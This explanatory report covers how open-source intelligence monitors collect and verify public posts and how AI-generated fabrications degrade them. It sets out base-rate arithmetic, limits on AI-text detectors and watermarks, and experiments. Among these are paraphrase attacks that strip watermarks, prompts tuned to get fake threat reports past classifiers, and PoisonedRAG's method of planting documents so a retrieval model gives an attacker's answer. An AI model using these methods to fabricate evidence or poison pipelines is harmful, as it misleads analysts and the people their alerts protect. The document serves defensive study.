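# Open-source intelligence pipelines and AI-generated content

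## How open-source intelligence pipelines work and where generated content enters

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence that analysts draw from material anyone can read or buy: news, social media posts, satellite images, company filings and technical reports. The official US definition, in *The INT of First Resort*, the 2024–2026 strategy of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also requires that the information address a specific intelligence need. A folder of saved tweets is therefore not OSINT on its own. Newsrooms, human rights groups and security companies do this work as well as governments. Many journalists prefer the name "open-source investigations", a preference that *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (Di Salvo, 2026) attributes to the military connotations of "intelligence".

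Open-source intelligence became publicly known around the Arab Spring of 2011 and the Syrian civil war, when reporting in person became too dangerous. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes* lists the techniques of that period: archiving posts, scraping data and satellite images, and geolocation (matching a picture to a place on the map). Software now does much of this work. A pipeline is a chain of largely automated steps that collects public material, filters it, extracts claims, checks them and reports the results. A pipeline that runs continuously to detect or count one kind of event is called a monitor.

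AI models now generate some of the material that monitors read. The harm it does depends a good deal on which step of the pipeline it reaches.

### One post, step by step

Reuters built a system called Tracer to find breaking news on Twitter before its own journalists did. *Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) describes the system in enough detail to trace a single report through it. One such report began on 1 September 2016, when people started tweeting about an explosion at a SpaceX facility in Cape Canaveral.

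**Collection.** Tracer processed about 12 million tweets a day, roughly 2% of Twitter's total. Half came from a random sample and half from a stream that journalists defined with 376 keywords and 4,993 accounts. Tracer missed eyewitness tweets that fell outside both streams.

**Filtering.** Classifiers removed spam, advertisements and chit-chat, about 78% of the total. The designers tuned them to keep doubtful items and estimated that they lost under 1% of real news. Tracer then grouped the remaining tweets. Three tweets with similar content formed a cluster, and a cluster that matched no existing one counted as a new event. On an average day this produced 16,261 clusters, of which Tracer scored 6,695 as newsworthy.

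**Extraction of claims.** The software next had to work out what the clustered tweets said had happened, where, and on what scale. Tracer assigned a topic, turned place names into coordinates and chose one tweet as the headline, favouring the one closest to the cluster's average wording and penalising slang. For Cape Canaveral it picked a tweet that began "Awaiting verification and more news". Systems with language models can go further. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a framework for checking technical documents, breaks each text into claims made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and grades the evidence for each one.

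To verify a story, Tracer looked for its origin by tracing a retweet to the original, following a link to the page behind it, or searching for the earliest tweet on the subject. It factored the source's identity and credibility into a truth score between −1 and 1. As a cluster of tweets grew, replies such as "is this real?" and "just confirmed" provided more evidence. Human verifiers use slower methods, such as comparing footage from several angles, and can fail even when the material is authentic. Columbia Journalism Review recounts that after the October 2023 explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital, visual-investigation teams worked from bystanders' videos and in some cases contradicted one another.

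**Reporting.** Journalists saw Tracer's clusters on a screen with a five-dot truth indicator. Financial clients could also get a disaster feed of about 101 headlines a day, produced with no human involvement. The feed sent the Cape Canaveral headline at 09:27:12, about eight minutes before Reuters sent its own alert at 09:35:26. The explosion was real, but the feed was faster because it sent the headline labeled as not yet verified.

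The basic steps have changed little since, though language models now do most of them. *TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) describes a system of this kind that ran for 31 days in spring 2026, monitoring X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord for signs of cyber attacks. It collected 873,973 posts, grouped them into 184,240 clusters and issued 8,288 reports. A model summarised the posts in English, and software grouped them by shared technical traces or similar meaning. Four AI agents then investigated each serious cluster with outside tools such as domain registration lookups. Two judge models from different companies both had to approve a report before it went out. The system cost about $37 a day to run.

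### Four kinds of monitor

*Cyber threat feeds* list the web domains, file fingerprints and software flaws that attackers use, known as cyber threat intelligence (CTI). Security teams load the feeds into their defences, often automatically, so a false entry can block an innocent site. TIBlender falls into this category.

*Conflict maps and event databases* record who attacked whom, where and when. Researchers at the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED, 2023) code events by hand each week from fixed lists of sources, and the data go through three rounds of review. ACLED uses only social media accounts it has vetted and does not scrape social media in bulk. GDELT, a rival database, uses software to code articles from thousands of news outlets. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that one news event generates many rows in GDELT, so raw counts badly overstate the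 coverage. An invented story would presumably generate many rows too.

*AI incident trackers* collect reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the press and volunteers, then merge duplicates and sort the reports by type. They need to record real frauds that use deepfakes while keeping out made-up stories about such frauds, which would contaminate the data.

*Satellite tracking of data centres* follows the growth of computing power. Analysts combine commercial satellite images with permits and company statements, and estimate a site's electrical capacity from features such as its cooling equipment. A building is harder to fake than an online post, but analysts learn whose building it is and what is inside from ordinary text documents, which are easier to fake.

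### Generated content, fabricated content and what AI changed

Generated content is text, images, audio or video that an AI model produced, whether or not it is true. Fabricated content presents something untrue as real, whether a person or a model made it. People often treat the two as the same, and a monitor that does so will discard good information. For example, all 8,288 of TIBlender's reports are generated content, and human auditors found about 98% of those they sampled to be sound.

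People fabricated evidence long before they could generate it with AI. Simple methods include passing off a photo of an old fire or a different war as current, and staging a scene for the camera. Bot accounts can add the appearance of a crowd. In a more elaborate hoax on 11 September 2014, residents of St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, received text messages about a toxic release at a chemical plant, while dozens of Twitter accounts posted hundreds of tweets about an explosion there. Neither had happened. The journalist Adrian Chen, quoted in OODA Loop's *inside internet research agency an army of pro kremlin trolls wreaking havoc* (2015), wrote that the hoax used doctored CNN screenshots, working copies of local news sites, a custom YouTube video and a Wikipedia page that cited the video. He judged that it must have taken a team of programmers and content producers, and linked it to the Internet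 Research Agency in St Petersburg. In the Alabama Public Radio interview *Russian Trolls Spread False Information On The Internet* (2015), he described an employee there who worked from nine in the morning to nine at night with a quota of posts to fill.

A system built like Tracer could well have mistaken the hoax for news. Such a system treats three similar tweets as an event, and the hoax produced hundreds. Following the links would have led to a convincing copy of a newspaper's site. The correction came from outside the tweet stream, when the company and parish officials, who knew the plant was intact, said so.

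Generative AI first lowered the cost of producing false posts, which makes larger volumes possible. TIBlender's models summarised and analysed most of 28,000 posts a day for about $16 in model fees. Writing false posts in that quantity should cost about the same, without people working twelve-hour shifts. The same prices also help defenders. Variety may matter more to a pipeline than volume, because older methods left traces that software could look for. An image search can find the original of a recycled photo, and bots that share a script repeat its wording. A newly generated image has no original, and a model can give every account its own phrasing in any language.

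Real operations don't always use all of this. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes an Iran-based campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. The campaign placed almost 100 articles in online publications under the names of seven invented authors, and its operators used ChatGPT to revise English-language articles. A few hired writers could have produced that many articles, so AI seems to have contributed more to fluency than to volume. Inventing authors, the campaign's central fabrication, is an old technique.

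### Three harms and the steps they strike

*Planted falsehoods* are meant to cause a false alert. They are built to look real, so they pass collection and filtering, and verification has to catch them. Kelly Ihme of the US Army War College gives examples from the fighting between Iran and Israel in *You Can't Spell PAI Without AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), including an AI-altered video game image that Iran posted as a downed aircraft. Some AI platforms wrongly confirmed such fakes as real, which is a problem for any pipeline that uses a model as its checker. Poisoning is planting content in a system's sources or training data to make the system itself give wrong outputs. A speaker on a 2026 U.S. Army War College podcast asserted that adversaries already do this well to particular AI platforms.

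*Flooding* affects collection and filtering, where worthless material buries real reports. This can happen unintentionally, through spam and entertainment. Material that gets past the filter then takes up verifiers' time. Ihme argues that false information takes at least as much effort to handle as credible information. That sounds right, but it is her judgement as a practitioner, and she notes that peer-reviewed research on analysts' workload is lacking.

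*Doubt cast on authentic material* also harms verification, because analysts may reject real evidence, and it weakens reporting, because readers may reject a correct alert. A government can dismiss a genuine video of its own soldiers as AI-made, and the benefit it gains is called the liar's dividend. Detectors, which are classifiers that judge from the content alone whether AI made it, can have the same effect when they flag a real photograph as fake. This harm is the hardest to notice because, unlike a false alert, an event that a monitor wrongly discards leaves nothing for anyone to correct.

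### How to measure a monitor

Suppose a monitor for explosions scans 1,000 posts a day, and 20 of them each report a different real explosion. The base rate, the share of incoming items that report a real event, is 2%. The monitor flags 18 of the 20, so its recall, the share of real events it catches, is 90%. It also flags 49 of the other 980 posts, a false positive rate of 5%. Of the 67 alerts, 18 are true, so precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 27%.

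If 980 fabricated posts a day also arrive and the monitor wrongly passes 5% of them, the same rate as before, it sends out 49 more alerts and precision falls to 16%, even though the software works as well as it did. Recall is still 90% if staff check every alert. But if they can check only 67 alerts a day, in no special order, they will reach about 10 of the 18 true ones, and recall in practice drops to about 52%. A monitor has signal integrity when it keeps both precision and recall at acceptable levels. What counts as acceptable depends on the use. Many false alarms are acceptable for a news desk that can phone the local fire service, but not for a firewall that blocks sites automatically.

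Published error rates also need careful reading. Two security engineers audited 1,000 of TIBlender's reports and rejected 20. They also read 1,000 clusters that the severity filter had discarded and found six real threats, and 1,000 that the judge models had rejected and found nine. Nakano and colleagues call these false negative rates of 0.6% and 0.9%, but they are shares of the discarded clusters, whereas recall is the share of real threats that the system caught. The severity filter discarded 172,683 clusters. If 0.6% of them were real, the system missed about 1,000 threats there, compared with roughly 8,100 that it reported correctly. Recall across the two filters would then be roughly 88%, though sampling error allows anything from about 80% to 98%. That is still good, but well below the 99% that the published rates might suggest, and it excludes any threats lost during collection and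 clustering, which the audit did not cover.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, as in the explosion example, but it can't establish whether 5% of fabricated posts actually get through.

Controlled experiments can measure how well a detector finds fakes, at least the kinds the experimenters chose, because the experimenters know which items they planted. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussion on the messaging service Telegram, argues for this approach because studies of real channels cannot establish with certainty which ones are coordinated, or how well a detector would find a campaign. But such experiments may contain a far higher share of fakes than live data does. Liu and colleagues developed Tracer's truth score on a balanced set of true and false stories, then found that viral fakes made up under 0.01% of live clusters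 even in the autumn of 2016. (They counted only stories on one published list, so the true share was higher.) A test that works on a balanced set can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are that rare.

Measurements of live sources estimate how much generated content those sources contain. They usually depend on detectors, so detector errors carry over into the estimates. Much generated content is accurate, so these measurements cannot by themselves show that any monitor made a mistake. Case reports establish that a particular fake fooled particular people, and often how. They cannot show how often fakes succeed, because they leave out the ones that no one caught.

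Audits of working monitors come closest to answering the question, but what they show depends on what the auditors checked. *LEMONADE* (2025), a dataset built on ACLED's records, cites a review of 1,265 randomly chosen events in which fewer than 1% of the labels contained errors. The reviewers compared the events with ACLED's codebook, so a fabricated news report that a researcher had coded correctly could have passed. TIBlender's auditors likewise judged each report from its source posts and the system's own tool results, and nobody mounted an organised deception against the system during the trial. Researchers have generally tested AI agents in this field only under benign conditions, according to the 74-study review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026).

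## What theory says about filtering out fabricated reports

In the explosion example at the end of the last section, one post in fifty reported a real explosion. Most monitors look for rarer events, which makes their alerts less reliable. Suppose a monitor scans 100,000 posts a month and 50 of them report real events, each a different one. If its filter passes 95% of those 50 and only 0.5% of the rest, analysts receive about 48 true reports and 500 false ones, so only about 9% of alerts are true.

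Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He concluded that when break-ins are rare, the false alarm rate limits how well the software works. The same is true in the example. Passing all 50 real reports would raise the filter's precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16%. For half of the alerts to be true, the filter could let through only about one in 2,100 irrelevant posts.

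### Adding fabricated posts

Now 10,000 fabricated posts also arrive. The filter's 0.5% error rate was measured on ordinary irrelevant posts, such as jokes, adverts and old news, so it is a poor estimate of the share of fabricated posts that will pass. If the filter passes 5% of them, precision falls to about 4.5%. If it passes them at the same 95% rate as real reports, precision falls to about 0.5%, or one true alert in roughly 210.

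The table also assumes that analysts can check only 550 alerts a month and take them in no particular order.

| Fabricated posts | Alerts a month | Precision | Recall after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 547 | 8.7% | 95% |
| 10,000, of which 5% pass | 1,047 | 4.5% | 50% |
| 10,000, of which 95% pass | 10,047 | 0.5% | 5% |

The filter passes 95% of real reports in every row, so the rest of the loss comes from alerts that nobody has time to check. Analysts could start with the most convincing alerts, but fabricated posts are designed to be convincing. They could also tighten the filter until they can check every alert in the working week, but they would then lose more real reports.

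*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security: acting on every alarm costs too much, and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes waiting a while before acting on a signal. This makes sense for monitoring public posts, because other people may report the same event in the meantime.

### Corroboration and the Sybil attack

The value of those extra reports is easiest to see in odds. Suppose the odds that an alarming rumour is true are 1:1000, meaning one true rumour for every thousand false ones. By Bayes's theorem, a report that is ten times likelier to appear if the event happened than if it didn't multiplies those odds by ten, which is the report's likelihood ratio. One report raises the odds to 1:100, two to 1:10, and three to 1:1.

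Multiplying like this is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that once we know whether the event happened, one report tells us nothing more about whether another will appear. Three accounts run by one person are not independent. If that person posts the story from one account, it will also appear on the other two, so the extra posts add no information and the odds stay at 1:100. A monitor that counted the accounts separately would put the chance that the event happened at about 50%, when it is really about 1%.

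Even rare staging limits how much anonymous reports can prove. Suppose someone stages a full set of reports for one false rumour in a thousand. A full set is then at most 1,000 times more likely for a real event than for a false rumour, however many accounts it contains. If the odds that the event is real start at 1:1000, anonymous posts alone can't raise them above even.

*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, describes the general problem in peer-to-peer systems, where many separate computers share work. These systems often use redundancy to guard against faulty or hostile machines, but one hostile machine can pose as many, control a large part of the system and defeat the redundancy. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, this is always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having equal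 resources. He opened with a line from Judith Donath, that people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Language models reduce the time and energy needed to give each persona its own voice. They help less with other requirements, such as a phone number or a believable account history.

Reuters Tracer's three-tweet rule relied on this kind of redundancy, and its truth score was a partial defence against fabricated reports. ACLED goes further by vetting social media accounts, which gives its staff a role equivalent to Douceur's central authority. Vetting lowers recall, because the first witness to an event is often someone the staff don't know.

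Independent evidence can also come from a channel that the author of the posts doesn't control, such as a satellite image or, in a case like the 2014 Louisiana hoax, a phone call to the plant.

### A ceiling on detectors

A monitor might instead look for signs in the text that a model wrote it. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can do this.

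Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of text are. For any set of possible texts, there is some probability that a human-written text falls in it and some probability that a generated one does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text can come from both.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the detector's performance as the chance that it gives a randomly chosen generated text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

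The theorem is that, for every possible detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a generated text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so the share of generated texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Plotting the largest share of generated texts it can flag at each false positive rate and taking the area under the curve gives the formula.

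With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At the same TV, a detector that wrongly flags no more than 1% of human posts can catch at most 21% of generated ones. In the worst row of the table, such a detector would raise precision from 0.5% to about 0.6%. Catching 90% of generated text at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89, meaning that human and generated writing could hardly overlap.

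Later papers restate the limit more often than they change it. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) gives it as a minimum average error of ½(1 − TV) when human and generated texts are equally common, which is 40% at a TV of 0.2. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the same figure from standard decision theory, but argues that there is no single distribution of human writing or of AI writing, because AI output changes with the model, the prompt and later editing. A detector that separates one pair of sources well may fail on an untested pair.

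Even a detector that beat these limits could discard real reports, because genuine witnesses use AI too. If it caught 95% of generated text and wrongly flagged 5% of human text, and 40% of genuine witnesses used a model to translate or tidy their posts, it would discard most of those witnesses' reports. The monitor's recall would drop from 95% to 56% before analysts reviewed any reports.

### Judging more text at once

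Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the ceiling applies to a judgement of a single text. In their example, an investigator who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot can collect many of its posts and judge them together.

If the total variation distance (TV) between model and human text is 0.1, there is some collection of possible texts that contains, say, 30% of what the model writes and 20% of what people write. A single post is therefore weak evidence of who wrote it. Among 300 independent posts, though, about 90 will fall in that collection if the model wrote them and about 60 if a person did, a difference that chance will rarely erase. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the TV between a set of independent model texts and a set of independent human texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow. The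 number of texts a good detector needs grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts.

When TV is 0.1, Sadasivan's ceiling limits AUROC on one text to about 0.6. By the formula in Chakraborty and colleagues' proof, reaching 0.9 takes about 300 texts. The proof assumes that the best detector always reaches Sadasivan's ceiling, which isn't true in general, and a more cautious calculation without that assumption gives about 460. Either way, the number of texts needed grows as 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. Posts on the same topic tend to depend on one another, so each adds less evidence, and Chakraborty and colleagues add a term to the formula to account for this.

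The two theorems are compatible. According to Schnell, Sadasivan and colleagues show what happens as the sources become more similar, while Chakraborty and colleagues show how much additional evidence helps tell them apart when some difference remains. Theorists have since extended Chakraborty and colleagues' reply. For example, *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) adds upper bounds that also depend on text length.

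The amount of text needed in practice is less settled. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey, interprets the theorem to mean that around 500 words should be enough even when TV is very small, and suggests combining short posts from the same author. But no fixed word count is enough in general, because the length required grows without limit as TV shrinks. It also depends on the kind of text. In experiments where the detector had access to the generating model, *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) needed 20–30 tokens (words or pieces of words) for news and creative writing but 50–100 for factual passages, where people and models write alike. This is a disadvantage for monitors, because they mostly look for facts.

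The reply also depends on knowing which posts come from the same source. If the 10,000 fabricated posts came from 33 accounts, the monitor could judge each account on about 300 posts. If they came from 10,000 accounts, it would have only one post from each, and the single-text ceiling would apply again. This is a form of the Sybil problem, and it suggests that the cost of an account protects a monitor more than the quality of its detector does.

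An attacker can also reduce the total variation distance (TV) between generated and human text. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) models a process that is calibrated on human samples and then rewrites generated text repeatedly. Under its assumptions, the number of rewriting steps needed to come within a given TV of human text grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. To halve the remaining distance, the attacker would need a fixed number of extra steps and about four times as many human samples, which can presumably be reused, while the monitor would need four times as much text for every judgement.

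Theorists disagree about whether the variety of human writers makes AI-generated text easier or harder to detect. Chakraborty and colleagues think it helps detection, because a model will struggle to match the whole human population exactly, and any difference can be detected given enough text. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) treats the same variety as a barrier to judging one text at a time, regardless of the AI model's quality. The second argument seems stronger for monitoring public posts, because a fabricator has to imitate only one plausible kind of witness, while the detector has to avoid flagging real witnesses of every kind, including people writing in a second language or under fire.

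### The watermark theorem

A watermark deliberately increases the total variation distance (TV) between generated and human text. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each word is chosen, and the generator favours green ones. A reader wouldn't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words and find more than chance would explain.

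Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that a strong watermark is impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. The theorem covers every scheme, including those with a secret key, and the attacker needn't know which scheme the generator uses.

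It rests on two assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker can check quality, meaning whether a candidate text answers the original prompt as well as the marked text did.
- The attacker can make small random changes that keep the quality up at least some of the time. A long enough series of such changes must be able to reach any other good answer, and must eventually "forget" where it began.

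The attacker starts from the watermarked text, changes a few words, keeps the new version only if the quality has held, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random draw from all the good answers. That draw doesn't depend on the secret key, so the detector flags the result no more often than it flags text without a watermark. In the simpler version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about half of (1 − the false positive rate), or 45% for a detector that wrongly flags 10% of texts without a watermark. The factor of one half is there because this version makes its assumption only about answers of at least median quality. Extending the assumption to weaker answers brings the probability close to 90% for the same detector.

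The attack preserves the text's quality but can change its meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a student who cheats on an essay can submit any essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase of the watermarked one. Someone who wants a convincing eyewitness account of an explosion is in much the same position, since an account from a different invented witness would work as well.

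Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which survive a defined set of changes, at minimum plain copying and pasting. These can catch people who make little effort to remove them, or keep generated text out of training data. The theorem also doesn't apply to cryptographic records of where a file came from. Zhang and colleagues add that in many cases of disinformation, verifying the source matters more than knowing whether AI made the content, which fits a monitor's needs well. Weak watermarks would still let a monitor filter out reports from careless fabricators, which may make up most of a flood.

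*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the theorem's assumption that repeated edits remove the traces of the original text. The researchers put texts through up to 1,000 rounds of edits, then asked language models which of two originals each text had come from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the edited texts still clearly depended on their originals. Automated judges of quality were also unreliable. The best scored 77% on a standard accuracy measure (F1) against human ratings, and attacks that relied on such judges removed the watermark about a quarter of the time. The theorem's conditions therefore didn't hold for these attacks, but watermarks may still be unsafe, because a text can lose its watermark while keeping enough of its topic and structure to be easily traced to its original.

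*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects to the quality assumption for program code, because no general procedure can check whether a program does exactly what a prompt asked. The objection is weaker for short posts, because a fabricator can judge them by reading.

In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) model a watermark as a string of symbols, each of which the attacker corrupts independently. If there are two possible symbols, no watermark can both survive the corruption of more than half the string and avoid flagging unmarked content. With q possible symbols, the threshold is 1 − 1/q. Working schemes exist below it, so the limit is exact for this model. In practice, cropping and resizing an image was enough to cross the threshold for one recent scheme.

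*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) proposes marking the meaning of a text or image instead of its exact words or pixels, so that the mark survives edits that preserve content. This is a possible way forward, although the theorem still applies in principle because Zhang and colleagues' attack can change the meaning. A fabricator who needs one particular false claim, however, can change the meaning less than a student who needs any decent essay.

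### What the formulas take as given

Every result here depends on inputs that can't be derived from theory, including how much attackers will spend. The figures of 10,000 fabricated posts and one staged rumour in every thousand false ones are assumptions about what people will bother to do. Removing a watermark plainly takes little computing. Sadasivan and colleagues needed about 36 seconds to paraphrase a 300-token passage five times, so 10,000 such passages would take about 100 hours. An attacker who has an equally good model without a watermark can skip this step. The price of 10,000 believable accounts is harder to estimate, and so is whether anyone wants to fool a given monitor enough to pay it.

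Theory also doesn't tell us how close real generators are to the limits. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better models will bring TV down, but they acknowledge that measuring it for real text is extremely difficult because there are so many possible texts. Instead, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, compared sequences of groups, and found that TV fell as GPT-2 models, from 2019, grew larger. Merging words into groups can only hide differences, so the true distances were at least as large as their estimates and perhaps much larger. The watermark theorem has a similar gap, since Harel-Canada and colleagues found it infeasible to calculate how many edits a real text needs before the result no longer depends on the original. A monitor's designer therefore can't calculate whether the ceiling for a current model's thirty-word eyewitness posts is nearer 0.6 or 0.99.

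## Experiments that poison text pipelines, and the defences tested

The table in the last section used two assumed values, 5% and 95%, for the share of fabricated posts that get past the filter. Researchers have measured that share for one kind of monitor, the cyber threat feed, by writing fake reports and testing them on people, classifiers and language models. The results depend in good part on which fakes, readers and rules the researchers chose.

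### Fake reports and expert readers

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021), described in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*. They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, for 23 hours on 1,000 articles from the blog Krebs on Security, 16,000 entries from public databases of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. Given the first sentence of a real report, the model wrote a new continuation. When one such sentence introduced APT41 as a state-sponsored espionage group, the continuation placed the group in Moscow, although APT41 is Chinese.

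Ten cybersecurity professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each labelled 28 real and 28 generated texts as true or fake. They judged 220 of the 280 fakes to be true, or 79%. But they also judged only 206 of the 280 real texts to be true, or 74%. A verdict of "true" was therefore about 0.94 times as likely for a real report as for a fake one, and in the odds arithmetic of the last section it carried almost no information. Overall the professionals got 47.5% right. (The paper's text also gives 36.8%, which doesn't match its own table of results.)

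The participants couldn't use a search engine, and a quick search would have exposed the error about APT41. So the experiment measured what experts can tell by reading, which is less than they can find out at work. GPT-2 is also long obsolete. The fakes that participants caught had more language errors than the ones they missed, and current models rarely make such errors. But better prose probably wouldn't raise the 79% much, since these fakes were already as believable as the genuine reports. The bigger change since 2021 is that current models can write a chosen falsehood and keep the details consistent, whereas GPT-2 produced falsehoods at random, such as a wrong version number for a WordPress plugin.

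The team then ran a fake sentence through software that turns threat reports into a knowledge graph, a database of things joined by labelled relations. The sentence was about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers reached many organisations through a supplier's network software, and it wrongly described a user clicking an icon. The software recorded "clicks an icon" as one of the campaign's methods, and a query for campaigns that used this method then returned SolarWinds. No step in the pipeline compared the claim with anything else. However, the researchers put the sentence in by hand and kept all their fakes off the public web, so they did not test whether a real system would have collected it.

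Ranade and colleagues also describe a poisoning attack, demonstrated by researchers at the security company McAfee, that did pass through a public source. An attacker uploaded altered copies of a ransomware sample to VirusTotal, a shared malware database, and several detection systems that used the database then classified the altered files as that ransomware.

Later studies with newer generators got similar results from human readers. Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, tuned a compressed version of TinyLlama, a small open model, on one desktop computer and selected its most realistic output. Their 21 participants, ten professionals and eleven cybersecurity students, sorted 50 real and 50 generated texts and got 49.95% right on average. They labelled 43% of both the generated and the real texts as generated. Huang, Sun and colleagues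 (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected*, found that their annotators couldn't tell generated threat reports from genuine ones, and that a background in computer science didn't help.

Some language models did much better. On the same 100 texts, GPT-4o scored 52% and Llama 4 scored 66%, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%. Even Gemini's flags would be mostly wrong in a feed where generated texts are rare. It caught 46 of the 50 generated texts and wrongly flagged 9 of the 50 real ones. At those rates, in a feed of 10,000 reports that included 100 generated ones, it would correctly flag 92 and wrongly flag about 1,780.

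Pietrzak and colleagues also built their own detector, which reached 98.5% accuracy on texts similar to its training data. On the hand-picked set it caught every generated text but flagged 16 of the 50 real ones. At that rate, a monitor that used it as a filter would lose about a third of its genuine reports.

The software in these tests checked whether a model had written a text, not whether the text was true. Janku, Xiao and Caris, in *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, came closer to what a monitor needs by using language models to check whether reported threats were authentic. They had only moderate success with partly genuine reports, the kind a competent forger would presumably write.

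### Getting past the filter

Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, tested the software filtering that determines which texts reach human readers. They used a specialised classifier that other researchers had built to pick out security-related tweets. Shafee and colleagues had GPT-4o write texts that looked like threat reports but had no security content, such as a software upgrade notice laid out like a vulnerability alert, and revised the prompt until the classifier accepted more than 80% of the output. Three analysts then removed 1,340 of the 11,074 texts because they didn't resemble security reports.

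The classifier accepted 97% of the remaining fakes. GPT-4o, used as a filter, accepted 75%, including many it had written, and GPT-5-mini accepted 68%. With the original prompt, the classifier had accepted 87% and each general model 51%. The researchers had revised the prompt against the classifier alone, so the rise for the other two suggests that a forger who revises a prompt to beat one filter can also get more fakes past another. Longer passages from threat reports gave similar results.

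These pass rates are close to the worst row of the last section's table, in which about one alert in 210 was true. They apply to an attacker who can test texts on a filter and discard the weak ones. Without the analysts' screening, the classifier's acceptances would be 85% of everything GPT-4o wrote. A better relevance filter would have rejected these texts because they weren't about security, but it would not reject a false report about a real product, which is on topic. I expect the 5% row to be optimistic for carefully made fakes, whatever the filter.

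Shafee and colleagues also tried flooding the classifier with ten model-written paraphrases of each real security tweet, and it accepted 88% of the 110,740 paraphrases. It also accepted 82% of 23,547 texts made by swapping product names, attack types and similar details between real tweets. The paraphrases were mostly true, so accepting them was not an error in itself, but analysts would have to read the same report ten times. Shafee and colleagues tested only the classifier, not how many copies a later grouping step, like the one in TIBlender, would have merged. Grouping would help less against the swapped texts, since each one describes a different and usually false threat.

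### Planting a document for a model to fetch

Many newer pipelines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each question, the software fetches the most relevant documents from a collection, and a language model writes an answer from them. An attacker who wants a false answer must get the software to fetch a planted document and the model to accept it.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, state this formally. Let D be the collection, Γ the set of planted texts, Q the question and R the answer the attacker wants. The software scores every text for similarity to Q and fetches the k highest, a set written E(Q; D ∪ Γ). A planted text P should meet two conditions:

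- **Retrieval:** P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ), so P is among the k texts fetched.
- **Generation:** LLM(Q, P) = R, so the model answers R when P is the only text it has.

The two conditions can conflict, because a text that merely repeated the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer. Meeting both doesn't guarantee success, since the model normally reads P alongside other texts. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that works alone will also make R more likely when the model reads it with others. Most defences try to prevent this.

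In the main experiment, the attacker couldn't read the collection, query the model or inspect the retrieval software. The researchers planted five texts for each question. The table shows how often the system then gave the attacker's answer on three standard sets of questions. The Self-RAG and CRAG designs assess the fetched texts before relying on them, and the agent chose its own searches over several steps.

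| Question set | Basic RAG | Self-RAG | CRAG | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 77% | 78% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 87% | 76% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 91% | 73% | 74% | 52% |

The Natural Questions collection held about 2.7 million genuine texts, and the attack worked as well on 21 million passages from Wikipedia. The size of the collection gave no protection because the software fetched only five texts, and about 96% of them were planted. The model therefore usually read only false documents. The 97% success rate shows that a model will repeat what its sources agree on, even when its training should have taught it otherwise. The attack succeeded less often when the software fetched more than five texts, because they then included genuine ones.

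*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question, which is easier to place and harder to notice than five. It still reports higher success than earlier attacks.

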